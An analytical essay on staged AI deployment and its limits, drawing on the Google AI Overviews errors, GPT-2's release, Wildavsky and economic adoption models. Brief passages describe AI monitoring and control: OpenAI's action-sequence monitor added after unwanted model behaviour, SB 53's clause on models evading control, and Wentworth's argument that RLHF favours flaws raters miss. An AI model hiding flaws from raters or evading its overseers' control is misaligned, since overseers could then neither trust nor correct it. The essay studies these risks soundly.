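# Observe and Mitigate: Learning from AI Deployment, and the Harms That Need Precaution Instead

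## What observe and mitigate means

Observe and mitigate is a strategy for making a new technology safe. The developer releases the technology in widening stages, watches for harm at each stage, and adds safeguards against the harm it finds. A safeguard is any measure that makes harm rarer or less severe, such as a filter on a chatbot's answers or a limit on who may use it. Researchers at Google DeepMind named the strategy in an April 2025 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.

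Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that the effects of a new technology are hard to forecast and that rules introduced too early have drawbacks. They conclude that, for many risks, "the majority of safety progress" should come from observing and mitigating. They recommend that the developer deploy in multiple stages "with increasing scope", each with systems for detecting the risks that arise in practice, such as monitoring, incident reporting and bug bounties (standing offers to pay outsiders who find and report flaws). Once a risk appears, the developer can bring in stricter measures and target them better than it could have beforehand.

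They write that some precautionary safeguards are appropriate from the outset, so the strategy leaves room for guesses made in advance, even though most of the progress is meant to come from observing harms and mitigating them. For severe harms, which they define as incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity, they call the strategy "insufficient". They say developers have to put safeguards against these harms in place before there is clear evidence that the harm will occur. That means acting on weak evidence, a difficulty they call the evidence dilemma. The rest of the paper, more than a hundred pages, is about severe harms, which explains why the strategy they recommend for most other risks gets a single paragraph.

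These systems are mostly built on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The models that meet this definition change every few months, which makes it hard to write rules for them. One legal solution is to set a fixed threshold for the amount of computation used in training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models that fall under the European Union's AI Act, depends on legal thresholds of this kind, unlike the company's older Preparedness Framework, which contains its own rules for the most serious risks.

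### One flaw, followed through the loop

The strategy is a loop of four steps: release a system, observe how it behaves, fix its flaws, and widen the release. Shah and colleagues mention in passing a flaw that went through all four steps. In 2024, Google's search engine advised people to add glue to pizza so that the cheese would stick.

The advice came from AI Overviews, the short AI-written summaries that Google places among its search results. Google had released them in steps. They began in May 2023 as part of an opt-in experiment, and in March 2024 Google started testing them on a subset of ordinary users, as the trade publication Search Engine Land reported. In May 2024 Google released them to everyone in the United States.

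Observation followed within about two weeks, mostly by people outside the company. They posted absurd summaries on social media, including one that answered "How many rocks should I eat?" as if it were a serious question. Google said in *AI Overviews*, a post about the episode, that it had tested the feature extensively before launch, with red-teaming exercises (in which people deliberately try to make the system fail), evaluations on samples of typical queries, and trials on a share of live search traffic. But practically nobody had ever asked Google how many rocks to eat, so a sample of typical queries was unlikely to include the question. The glue suggestion came from a joke on a discussion forum, which the system repeated as advice. Google also said that many of the posted screenshots were fake, and that summaries giving dangerous answers about smoking in pregnancy or leaving dogs in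 cars had never appeared. Someone had to separate the real reports from the fake ones before anyone could learn from them.

Google looked for patterns in the failures instead of correcting queries one by one, and made more than a dozen changes. The changes most relevant to the glue answer limited satirical material and the use of forum posts in answers that could mislead. Others detected nonsensical questions or kept the summaries from appearing where they had not proved helpful.

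Google then widened the release. In August 2024 it added six countries, including India, Brazil and the United Kingdom (*New ways to connect to the web with AI Overviews*). In October it added more than a hundred, and Venkatachary (2024) expected the summaries to reach over a billion people a month (*AI Overviews in Search are coming to more places around the world*). By June 2026 they reached 2.5 billion (Gülen, 2026, *Google says AI Overviews reach 2.5 billion monthly users*).

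This case demonstrates the strategy fairly well, because the flaw had a cause that engineers could identify, the harm was small, and a targeted repair came within weeks. It shows less about how to decide when to expand a release. TechSpot reported that the AI company Oumi, working for *The New York Times*, checked 4,326 Google searches and found the summaries accurate 85 percent of the time in October 2025 and 91 percent by February 2026. Oumi did the checking with AI tools, which also make mistakes. But if the percentages are even roughly right, Google had fixed the jokes and expanded to a billion users with a good deal of ordinary error remaining. The loop has no built-in standard for how much error is acceptable at the next stage, so the developer, or somebody with authority over the developer, has to set one.

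An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. On the usual understanding of harm, a cook who reads the glue answer and ignores it has had a near miss at most. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily* (2026) applies a broader meaning of harm, and classifies the summaries' errors as an incident on the grounds that receiving false information is itself harmful. (The entry is from an online monitor whose labels are not the OECD's official views.) Depending on which meaning they use, two people can agree on all the facts about a product and still count very different numbers of incidents.

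The loop can also run on a much smaller scale. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its own staff access to a model built to work alone for long periods. The staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, where earlier controls had looked at single ones. When it replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access only after this test. OpenAI could still switch the model off for everyone who had it when it found these flaws, whereas Google found its flaw when a whole country was using the product.

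### What the strategy is not

Both companies had tested before release, which people easily mistake for observe and mitigate. Testers choose the inputs or sample them from what people have asked before. After release, users bring purposes and questions that no tester thought of, and their reactions to the product change what they ask next. Google, for example, saw new nonsense searches that seemed designed to produce errors. Some trials are both a test and a first stage of release, such as the one Google ran on a small share of live traffic before the American launch. Companies can use both testing and observe and mitigate, and OpenAI presents them as a pair, arguing that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

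Iterative deployment, OpenAI's name for releasing successive models to the public to learn from their use, is closer to observe and mitigate. In a March 2025 post, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI wrote that it does this to understand safety and misuse, give society time to adapt, and put the benefits of AI into people's hands. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, emphasizes adaptation in *Our principles*. He writes that society needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability and work out what to do about it, and adds that iterative deployment is not the company's only safety strategy.

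Only one of those purposes, learning about safety and misuse, belongs to observe and mitigate. DeepMind's stages also widen the use of a single technology, while OpenAI's steps go from one model to the next. A company could deploy iteratively without any widening by giving each new model to every customer on the day it was finished. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, noted that the March 2025 post did not mention staged deployment, in which a small group gets a model before a larger one does. OpenAI has since broadened its use of "iterative deployment" to include the staff-only trial described in its 2026 account.

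Critics say that "observe and mitigate" is a polite name for releasing a product and seeing what happens. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". The charge is fair against some releases and unfair against others, depending on whether the developer decided beforehand what to look for, has a way to detect it, and can hold back the next stage if the results are bad. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, accepts iterative deployment for now, but only if developers use it partly to find out when to stop.

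A developer can plan to release a model in stages and still lose control of the release. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion first as a hosted service, running on computers the company controlled, and to publish the weights later. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A model with open weights is one whose weights the public can download, so its developer cannot withdraw it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stable Diffusion's weights leaked twelve days after the hosted release, so Stability AI could no longer keep the model at the hosted stage.

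### GPT-2 and the argument about it

Developers were releasing AI in stages well before DeepMind named the strategy. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (another word for weights) that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could write a page of fairly coherent text, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) said the company was withholding the full model and publishing a much smaller version. It called the decision an experiment and said OpenAI was not sure it was right. Academic language researchers mostly disliked the decision. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) recorded their complaints, including that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was after publicity.

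Three months later, in a May update to the announcement, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release. The purpose was to let people assess each model, discuss its implications and "evaluate the impacts of release after each stage". OpenAI released progressively larger models, as follows.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version (parameters) | What OpenAI reported at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Fears of misuse; full model withheld |
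| May | 355 million | Larger versions shared privately with research partners |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups known to have replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

Between stages, OpenAI and its partners analyzed risks and benefits as the models grew, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). In August OpenAI said that malicious use of the 774-million version, or a finding by a partner, could still change the plan for the last step. By November researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91 and the previous size 6.72, and OpenAI gave this small gain as a reason for going ahead. But partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda, and OpenAI conceded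 that it could not be aware of every threat.

GPT-2 went through the release, observation and widening steps of the four-step loop, but with very little fixing. Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI could not repair or recall it. OpenAI could withhold the next larger version, but even that would not have worked for long, because several other groups could already build the model.

Six years later the company gave its own account of the episode. In the March 2025 post OpenAI contrasted two pictures of how AGI might arrive. In a "discontinuous" world it comes as a sudden jump, and all anyone can do beforehand is practise, by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". That, the company wrote, was how it had treated GPT-2. In a continuous world each system teaches developers how to make the next one safe, and this was why it had adopted iterative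 deployment. (thezvi quotes the passage with "disproportionate" in place of "outsized", so OpenAI appears to have softened it after publication.)

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, worked on the release and is listed first on the May 2019 update. He replied that GPT-2's launch was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He said none of the caution was based on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

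The 2019 documents support Brundage's account of what OpenAI did, at least from May onwards. The February announcement is more ambiguous, since it promised only a further public discussion in six months. There is some evidence for the company's account of why OpenAI did it. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research if it succeeded in building AGI, and that OpenAI was creating them. That sounds like practice for a later moment, though Clark didn't say the moment would be sudden. Altman has since partly supported both accounts, saying that the worry about GPT-2 was "misplaced" but that it led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment.

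Brundage objected more to the lesson readers might take from the story. He wrote on X that the post seemed to set up a burden of proof under which concerns are alarmist and only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger justifies holding back, which he called "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". GPT-2 is a poor precedent for that burden of proof because OpenAI released it in stages to find out whether people would misuse it, and could not have known in February 2019 that it would find no strong evidence of misuse by November.

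## The argument for learning from use

OpenAI could only find out how people would use GPT-2 by releasing it. The argument for learning about a technology's harms from its use is older than language models. Its best-known advocate was the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. *Searching for Safety* (1988) defended trial and error against "trial without error", his term for the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee that it will do no harm.

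In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) argued that people learn from error, so a rule that forbids error also forbids learning. He wrote that the steam engine would never have survived such a test. He used the phrase "trial without error" in a letter to the magazine *American Scientist*, dated four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

As an argument for releasing AI systems in stages, this needs five premises:

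1. The harms of a new technology are hard to forecast.
2. Safeguards built on bad forecasts cost benefits without reducing harm.
3. Use reveals harms that testing misses.
4. Early errors are small.
5. People can correct the errors.

Someone could accept everything here about forecasting and testing and still reject learning from use, because it is worthwhile only if the harm done while learning is small and somebody can act on the lessons.

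### Forecasts and the safeguards built on them

In June 2020 OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its models through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes the first two years. The company had built its rules and detection systems around the dangers that research had led it to expect, such as misleading political content written with GPT-3 and malware written with Codex, a model for writing code. It then stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation, including sending spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

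This is decent evidence that forecasts of misuse go wrong, though it is weaker than it looks. OpenAI could only count the misuse it detected. Spammers are easier to detect because they send many similar messages, while a government running a propaganda campaign has reason to look like an ordinary customer, so the count will overrepresent spammers. OpenAI also wrote that it had foreseen some of the misuse and only underestimated how common it would be, which is a smaller failure than missing a kind of harm altogether.

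Forecasting can also become easier. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of Wildavsky's book and several others, points out that many hazards come to light through scientific study and careful monitoring, and argues that better theory would improve prediction. Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, preventing a harm before it occurs, from resilience, being able to recover from it afterwards. By Short's account, he preferred anticipation only when people can predict what will happen and also know what to do about it. If they lack either, he thought, prevention may do more harm than good.

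Shah and colleagues support their claim that premature safeguards backfire with one example, the deregulation of American airlines, which they say had significant economic benefits and no adverse effect on safety. The example doesn't fit very well, because the 1978 law removed controls on fares and routes and left the safety rules in place. The fare and route controls also dated from the 1930s, so it is odd to call them premature. Airline deregulation shows that economic regulation can cost a lot and add nothing to safety, but Shah and colleagues need to show that *safety* measures introduced too early do the same.

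OpenAI gives a better example in a footnote. Earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand, so the company expected long texts to be the danger and capped the length of GPT-3's output. A pilot study then showed that the caps, which restricted customers who wanted long documents, had little effect on how often people broke OpenAI's rules. The company came to think that short posts, which can amplify misleading content, might be the greater risk.

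Rules can also discourage invention. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a potential extension of product liability. This is evidence only of lost benefits, and the threat of liability may also have prevented some injuries.

None of this shows that early safeguards usually fail. To curb spam, OpenAI limited how fast customers could send requests, and it found that the limits also helped customers control their spending. A safeguard that imposes little burden and is easy to remove can be justified without a very good forecast. The worry about premature safeguards applies most to rules that are burdensome or hard to repeal.

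### What testing misses

OpenAI also found that academic tests often did not reflect the risks it saw in practice. Some were too narrow, such as those that measured only gender bias about occupations. Some used multiple-choice questions, although customers were using the models to write text. The tests could also leave out kinds of output, such as erotic content, that OpenAI had found to accompany misuse. OpenAI built its own measures and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to fill these gaps.

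A careful tester could have closed some of those gaps without releasing anything. Gans identifies a kind of effect that is much harder to find before release. Laboratory tests can measure a system's direct effects, but not how people and institutions will adjust once everybody has it. For instance, generative AI may demotivate students by making them harder to assess, but over a longer period give them new and more personal ways to learn. A test before release would be more likely to catch the harm than the benefit. So relying on testing alone can delay harmless products as well as let harmful ones through.

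But use reveals a harm only if someone is looking for it and can measure it. After two years of deployment, OpenAI wrote that its internal studies of social impact had "often raised more questions than answers", and that it lacked a good understanding of its models' net economic effects. It also wrote that deployment had taught it "far more than would have been possible through research alone", but nobody had spent the same two years and money on research without a product to compare. OpenAI was selling access to its models at the time, so it had a commercial interest in believing this.

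Altman went further in a 2025 interview, which *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes. He said he expected serious or potentially serious problems in cybersecurity and biology, and that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". The evidence from spam and racist role-play doesn't support such a strong claim. It shows that use revealed some harms that tests had missed, but not that tests miss the worst harms or that use would be a tolerable way to learn about them.

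### Small errors and second chances

Staged release directly applies Wildavsky's advice to "sample the unknown in small doses". OpenAI first gave GPT-3 to a small private group and capped how much text each customer could generate. If something goes wrong while a system has a thousand users, it affects far fewer people than it would with a billion.

That reasoning works if harm grows with the number of users. Short objected that it may not, particularly in tightly coupled systems, where the failure of one part quickly sets off others. Lee Clarke's *Acceptable Risk?* (1989), which Short also reviewed, describes a switch failure in 1981 in the mechanical room of a state office building in Binghamton, New York. The resulting fire released a transformer's toxic coolant, and soot spread throughout the building and into the streets. The soot would have stayed in one room if New York State had not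 exempted itself from the fire code, which required sealed ventilation shafts. Lawsuits against the state soon totalled a billion dollars.

Wildavsky thought backup systems and competing firms keep errors small by dividing the risk, as long as one part can fail without the others failing too. He took this condition seriously enough to write in his 1979 letter that he would want to limit nuclear power if it ever seemed likely to dominate the energy industry. Copies of an AI model don't meet the condition well, because they all have the same flaws.

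In *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky list the resources a society needs to recover from harms that nobody predicted, including wealth, knowledge, energy and organizational capacity. They argue that societies with a lot of decentralized trial and error accumulate the most of these resources and are healthier as a result. Short gave governments part of the credit for better health, since their monitoring of public health might never have existed if they had waited for errors, as Wildavsky preferred.

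Timing is a harder problem. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, recounts a dilemma that David Collingridge formulated in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still change it but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, it may be so entrenched that it is very hard to change. Van de Poel presents gradual introduction, with monitoring, as a way round the dilemma, which can work if the effects appear before the technology is entrenched. ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after its launch, which left little time for its effects to appear first.

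The developer must also want to make the correction. Trial and error improves safety only if companies' short-term interests allow them to learn from their mistakes. Short wrote that this assumption "has not often stood up to empirical inquiry", and he said much the same of governments and unions.

Wildavsky, the best-known defender of trial and error, did not recommend it for errors that nobody could recover from. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could bring catastrophe, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". DeepMind's exception for severe harms is close to the one Wildavsky had already made.

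### People who did not agree to the trial

When a society learns from error, particular people suffer the errors, usually without being asked. Van de Poel calls introducing a technology with little operating experience a social experiment, and asks what would make one acceptable. He quotes a 2007 report by a European expert group that warned of citizens "routinely being enrolled without negotiation as experimental subjects". That description has fit Google's AI Overviews fairly well since Google extended them beyond volunteers.

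Van de Poel thinks informed consent, the usual safeguard in medicine, cannot serve the same purpose for technology. A developer often can't identify everyone its product will affect. Even if it could, requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else. People also can't give informed consent to risks that are still unknown.

He proposes sixteen conditions instead, which he derives from the ethics of medical research. Several are about learning and containing harm. Developers should first exhaust other reasonable ways of finding out about the risks, then monitor, scale up deliberately, and be able and willing to stop. A well-run staged release meets most of these. But the people in the experiment should also know about it, have some influence over how it runs, and be able to withdraw. A democratically legitimate body should approve it. Risks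 and benefits should fall fairly, vulnerable people should stay out or get extra protection or benefit, and harm should be reversible or, failing that, earn compensation. Observe and mitigate, as DeepMind describes it, has no step that provides for any of this. (Van de Poel does not offer the list as a checklist. Each condition is an obligation that a stronger moral reason can override.)

Wildavsky answered this objection by arguing that withholding a technology also imposes risks on people who never agreed to them. He argued in 1979 that paying extra for alternatives to nuclear power would hurt poor people, including their health, and that the real question is who will bear which risks. He was right that no option has everyone's consent. But it does not follow that the developer should choose, which is what happens if nobody else does, so his reply does not refute van de Poel's demand for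 approval by a legitimate body.

The objection also applies more strongly to some harms than others. Guerreiro and colleagues distinguish harms that people can avoid by not using a product from harms caused by other people's use of it. For example, someone who realizes that a chatbot is manipulating them can stop using it, but avoiding AI tools doesn't prevent a fraudster from using one to take their money.

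In their economic model, developers underestimate the harm to outsiders and do not bear all of it, so a regulator decides whether to permit full release or require a trial on a limited number of users. After a trial, the regulator either permits wider release or withdraws the product. Taxing developers for expected or actual harm generally works less well in the model, because the regulator cannot observe how risky developers believe their products are. Outsiders are still exposed to harm during the trial without their consent.

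### If time brings the news

Two other economic models address how fast a society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful, and they reach nearly opposite conclusions. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. With probability µ, the new technology will lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. A disaster that is coming arrives at a constant rate λ, so every year that passes without one is mildly good news. Society's belief in a coming disaster falls according to

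dµ/dt = −λµ(1 − µ)

Once the disaster strikes, every sector using the technology suffers damage, and more capable technology does more damage. With probability η, a sector then cannot stop using it. The economists' example is a school system that has adopted chatbots and can't get rid of them even after it becomes clear that they harm students' learning.

A sector should switch when the gain from switching now exceeds the expected loss. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is

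Q_N − Q_O > µλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are a sector's output with the new and the old technology, and g_N and g_O are the rates at which those outputs grow. Each unit of the new technology's output causes damage d, which is at least 1, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The left side is the extra output from switching. The bracket is the loss to a trapped sector, which is all the future output of the old technology plus the amount by which all future damage exceeds the new technology's output. The chance per unit of time that a sector becomes trapped is µλη.

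As the years pass without a disaster, µ falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. The condition then holds in more and more sectors, starting with those where the damage would be smallest, so the best path of adoption is gradual.

In a working-paper version under the same title, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assumed a 20 percent chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, a 50 percent chance of being unable to return to the old technology, damage of one to five times a sector's output, and a discount rate of 4 percent. If the new technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years and, under the condition above, no sector should switch for roughly the first 18. If it raises growth to 3.8 percent, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because the potential damage also grows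 faster, and because a short delay matters little when so much of the benefit lies far in the future. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that nobody knows the true figures for the values they assumed, so the timelines are best read as illustrations.

Private firms in the model switch to the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes that differ by sector would correct this. If the government can't impose those taxes, banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough would still help.

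The advice to wait depends on the model's assumption that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by saying that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. They had conceded in 2023 that early adoption might help people learn, or might increase the risks.

### If only use brings the news

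Gans starts from the opposite assumption. His model has two periods and a planner who chooses what share x of the possible adoption happens in the first. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period. If the technology is harmful it also causes damage d, which is larger than b, and partial adoption scales both down in proportion. The chance of discovering in the first period that a harmful technology is harmful is equal to x, so full adoption always exposes it and no adoption never does. If the first period passes quietly, the planner's belief that the technology is harmful falls from µ to

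µ(1 − x) / [µ(1 − x) + 1 − µ]

If the estimated chance of harm starts at 10 percent, seeing no harm at half adoption lowers it to about 5 percent. Seeing no harm at one-tenth adoption lowers it only to 9 percent, because a small trial would probably have missed the harm.

If adoption is reversible, the planner can learn from early adoption and stop after bad news. When both periods count equally, immediate full adoption is worthwhile for any chance of harm µ up to 2b/(d + b), where b is the benefit and d the damage. (Gans's January 2024 draft has d − b in the denominator, but its own payoff equations give d + b.) A planner who could not learn would adopt only up to b/d. With a benefit of 1 and damage of 8, being able to learn raises the highest acceptable chance of harm from 12.5 percent to about 22 percent. Between those two levels, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period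 to gain information.

Irreversibility weakens the case for adopting quickly, because earlier adoption can't be undone if bad news arrives. It gives a planner who would have adopted anyway a reason to hold back, though one who would otherwise not have adopted at all may still adopt a little in order to learn.

Gans calls learning that doesn't require adoption "lab learning". He thinks it suits medicines, building codes and physical products, because the laboratory resembles the world reasonably well for these. He thinks it suits AI less well where the harm depends on how people change their behaviour. The two models are therefore largely compatible, since they apply to different kinds of harm, and one AI system can cause both kinds.

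### The same technology under different assumptions

A small example shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose a technology has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, and full adoption yields 1 per period if it is safe and −7 if it is harmful. There are two equally weighted periods. One period of full adoption is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−7) = 0.2 on average.

| Assumptions | Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
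|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible; only use teaches | Adopt at once | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Reversible; only use teaches | Wait | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Irreversible; news arrives by itself | Adopt at once | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Irreversible; news arrives by itself | Wait | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Irreversible; a 10% trial reveals the truth | Adopt at once | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Irreversible; a 10% trial reveals the truth | Run the trial | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

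A planner who knows by the second period whether the technology is safe will adopt it only if it is, which is worth 0.9. If the planner can learn this only by using the technology, waiting leaves them facing the same gamble a period later, worth 0.2. If the information arrives without use, a planner who waits gets the 0.9 without gambling in the first period, whereas one who adopts early and can't reverse the decision is stuck with the gamble in both periods.

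The trial is worth almost as much as learning whether the technology is harmful without one, which is the basic argument for staged release. In the first period, the trial yields a tenth of 0.2, or 0.02. In the second, a safe technology goes to full adoption, and a harmful one stays in use at a tenth of full scale, for an average loss of 0.1 × 0.1 × 7 = 0.07.

The argument depends on a small trial revealing a lot. Under Gans's rule, a 10 percent trial has only a 10 percent chance of exposing a harmful technology, and its value drops to 0.28, less than the value of adopting at once. The best first-period share is then about 64 percent, which is worth 0.49 but is too large for most people to call a trial.

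The figures also depend on a trial at a tenth of the scale doing a tenth of the damage. Suppose instead that a harmful technology causes a one-time extra loss of 100 as soon as anyone uses it, even in a trial. The chance of harm is still 10 percent, so the expected extra loss is 10, and the value of the fully revealing trial falls from 0.85 to −9.15. Adopting at once is worth −9.6 and never adopting is worth 0, so the trial is no longer worth running, even though it would reveal just as much. It would become worthwhile again only if the chance of harm were below about 1.1 percent, or if the extra loss were below 8.5. Waiting for evidence that arrives without anyone using the technology is still worth 0.9, so a planner who fears this kind of loss should look for evidence that doesn't require a release.

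## Harms that cannot be learned from

Shah and colleagues set no exact threshold for when an incident harms humanity enough to count as severe. Existential harm, the permanent destruction of humanity, clearly counts. Harms that happen regularly don't, which rules out a self-driving car crash, since human drivers have fatal crashes all the time. For everything in between, they say society should decide based on how much risk it tolerates and what it regards as harm.

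A company can reasonably decline to draw this line for everybody else, but a developer about to release a model still has to know which harms it can wait to see before acting. The most concrete answers so far are two numbers that appear in both a California law and OpenAI's rules.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The definition, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces from the enacted text, covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will play a significant part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or in property damage or losses above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

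- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 partly to comply with this law. The framework covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk of a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in lost or damaged property, in a single incident. An incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would exceed California's threshold but not OpenAI's. This may not matter much in practice, because the word "including" leaves room for other severe harms. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025),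 an analysis of the bill, also shortens California's definition to "more than 50 deaths" in its opening summary, and mentions serious injury only when it sets out the definition in full.

Both numbers are far below DeepMind's standard. One airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, which is terrible but does not significantly harm humanity. Air crashes are also among the best examples of learning from failure, since investigators find the cause and airlines and manufacturers correct it. So people can learn from some harms that exceed the numerical threshold.

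### Six ways the loop breaks

A developer can learn from a harm only if the steps of the loop (release, observe, fix, widen) still work, and any of them can fail.

| What is true of the harm | Step that fails | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The first event is already unacceptable | Release | The evidence would be the disaster itself |
| Nobody can undo it | Fix | The lesson arrives when no repair is possible |
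| It appears late | Widen | The developer expands on a clean record that means little |
| It appears only at scale | Widen | Small stages look safe because they are small |
| It leaves no visible event | Observe | Nobody has anything to report |
| Someone is hiding it | Observe, then fix | People repair what they can see and leave the rest |

Several of these come up in Wentworth (2022), *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Wentworth observes that most engineering works by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. He argues that if this also works for very powerful AI, humanity probably survives. So if AI does kill everyone, the most likely reason is that this process failed somewhere, and people who want to prevent extinction should concentrate on the situations where it fails.

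That argument is about where to spend effort, and it doesn't show that failure is likely. It also treats the process as either working or not. A developer might catch nine out of ten dangerous flaws, and improving the process would then be very valuable.

In one of Wentworth's examples of failure, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop their software from reporting errors, so it fails silently and customers are no better off. Wentworth thinks the same thing happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and the developer trains the model towards the ones they rate highly. The training removes the flaws that raters notice and favours the flaws they miss, even if nobody intends to hide anything. He probably exaggerates when he calls RLHF "uniquely terrible", since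 by his own account it also fixes some real problems, and developers can look for the remaining ones with tests that they keep out of training.

Leaded gasoline made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test of an engine would have shown nothing wrong. The damage to people's minds became clear only after whole populations had used it for decades. But lead was already known to be poisonous, which was a reason for caution before that damage was observed. Countries did eventually remove lead from gasoline, so the loop of observing and mitigating worked in the end, but only after enormous harm.

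Sometimes a harm goes unnoticed because nobody has asked the right question. Wentworth imagines someone who gets an AI model to design a cheap fusion generator for the home. It works as promised and spreads around the world before anyone discovers that it is easy to turn into a bomb. Asking the AI what to look for doesn't fully solve this, because people may be unable to judge its answer. A medieval lord who had never seen gunpowder couldn't judge between one adviser who said that a strange powder would explode and another who said it gave visions of distant places.

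A failure can also destroy the means of repair. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability*, gives the example of Viking 1, a Mars lander that NASA could update by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update meant to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates, and NASA never regained contact. Developers who rely on switching off or rolling back an AI system have the same problem if the failure affects those controls.

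The size of a harm matters mainly for whether the first event is unacceptable. The other five failures can happen with harms of any size. Leaded gasoline did vast damage without any single incident that would have passed a threshold, and the dashboard could fail to show a fault that only annoyed customers. Every death is irreversible for the person who dies, but the loop can continue afterward if people can stop the cause and society can recover. It can't if the harm keeps spreading after they have found the cause.

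### Five hard cases

Shah and colleagues explicitly exclude a fatal robotaxi crash from this category. The crash is visible, investigators can look for the cause, and the operator can take its cars off the road. But the exclusion depends on the comparison with human drivers, who don't all make the same mistake at the same time. A faulty software update could make a whole fleet do so, which has no precedent in ordinary traffic. Such an event would probably fall outside SB 53 too, even if hundreds of people died, because an accidental crash is neither murder nor assault. The law would cover it only if the cars ran on a frontier model that had escaped its operator's control.

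Suppose a chatbot makes one user in ten thousand seriously mentally ill. With a billion users, that is 100,000 people, but a trial with a thousand users would most likely include none of them. The harm doesn't happen in a single incident, and a doctor who sees one patient can't tell how that patient would have fared without the chatbot. Under DeepMind's rule, the harm doesn't count as severe, because it happens regularly. Taken literally, the rule oddly implies that a harm can stop being severe by becoming common. Regularity is better treated as a rough sign that society has survived this kind of harm before.

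Observe and mitigate is still the right strategy for this case, but the developer has to look for the harm, for instance by comparing people who use different versions of the chatbot. It can then change the model and see whether users do better. Some of the affected users might kill themselves before anyone notices a pattern, so there is also a good argument for some safeguards from the first day, which DeepMind's version of the strategy allows.

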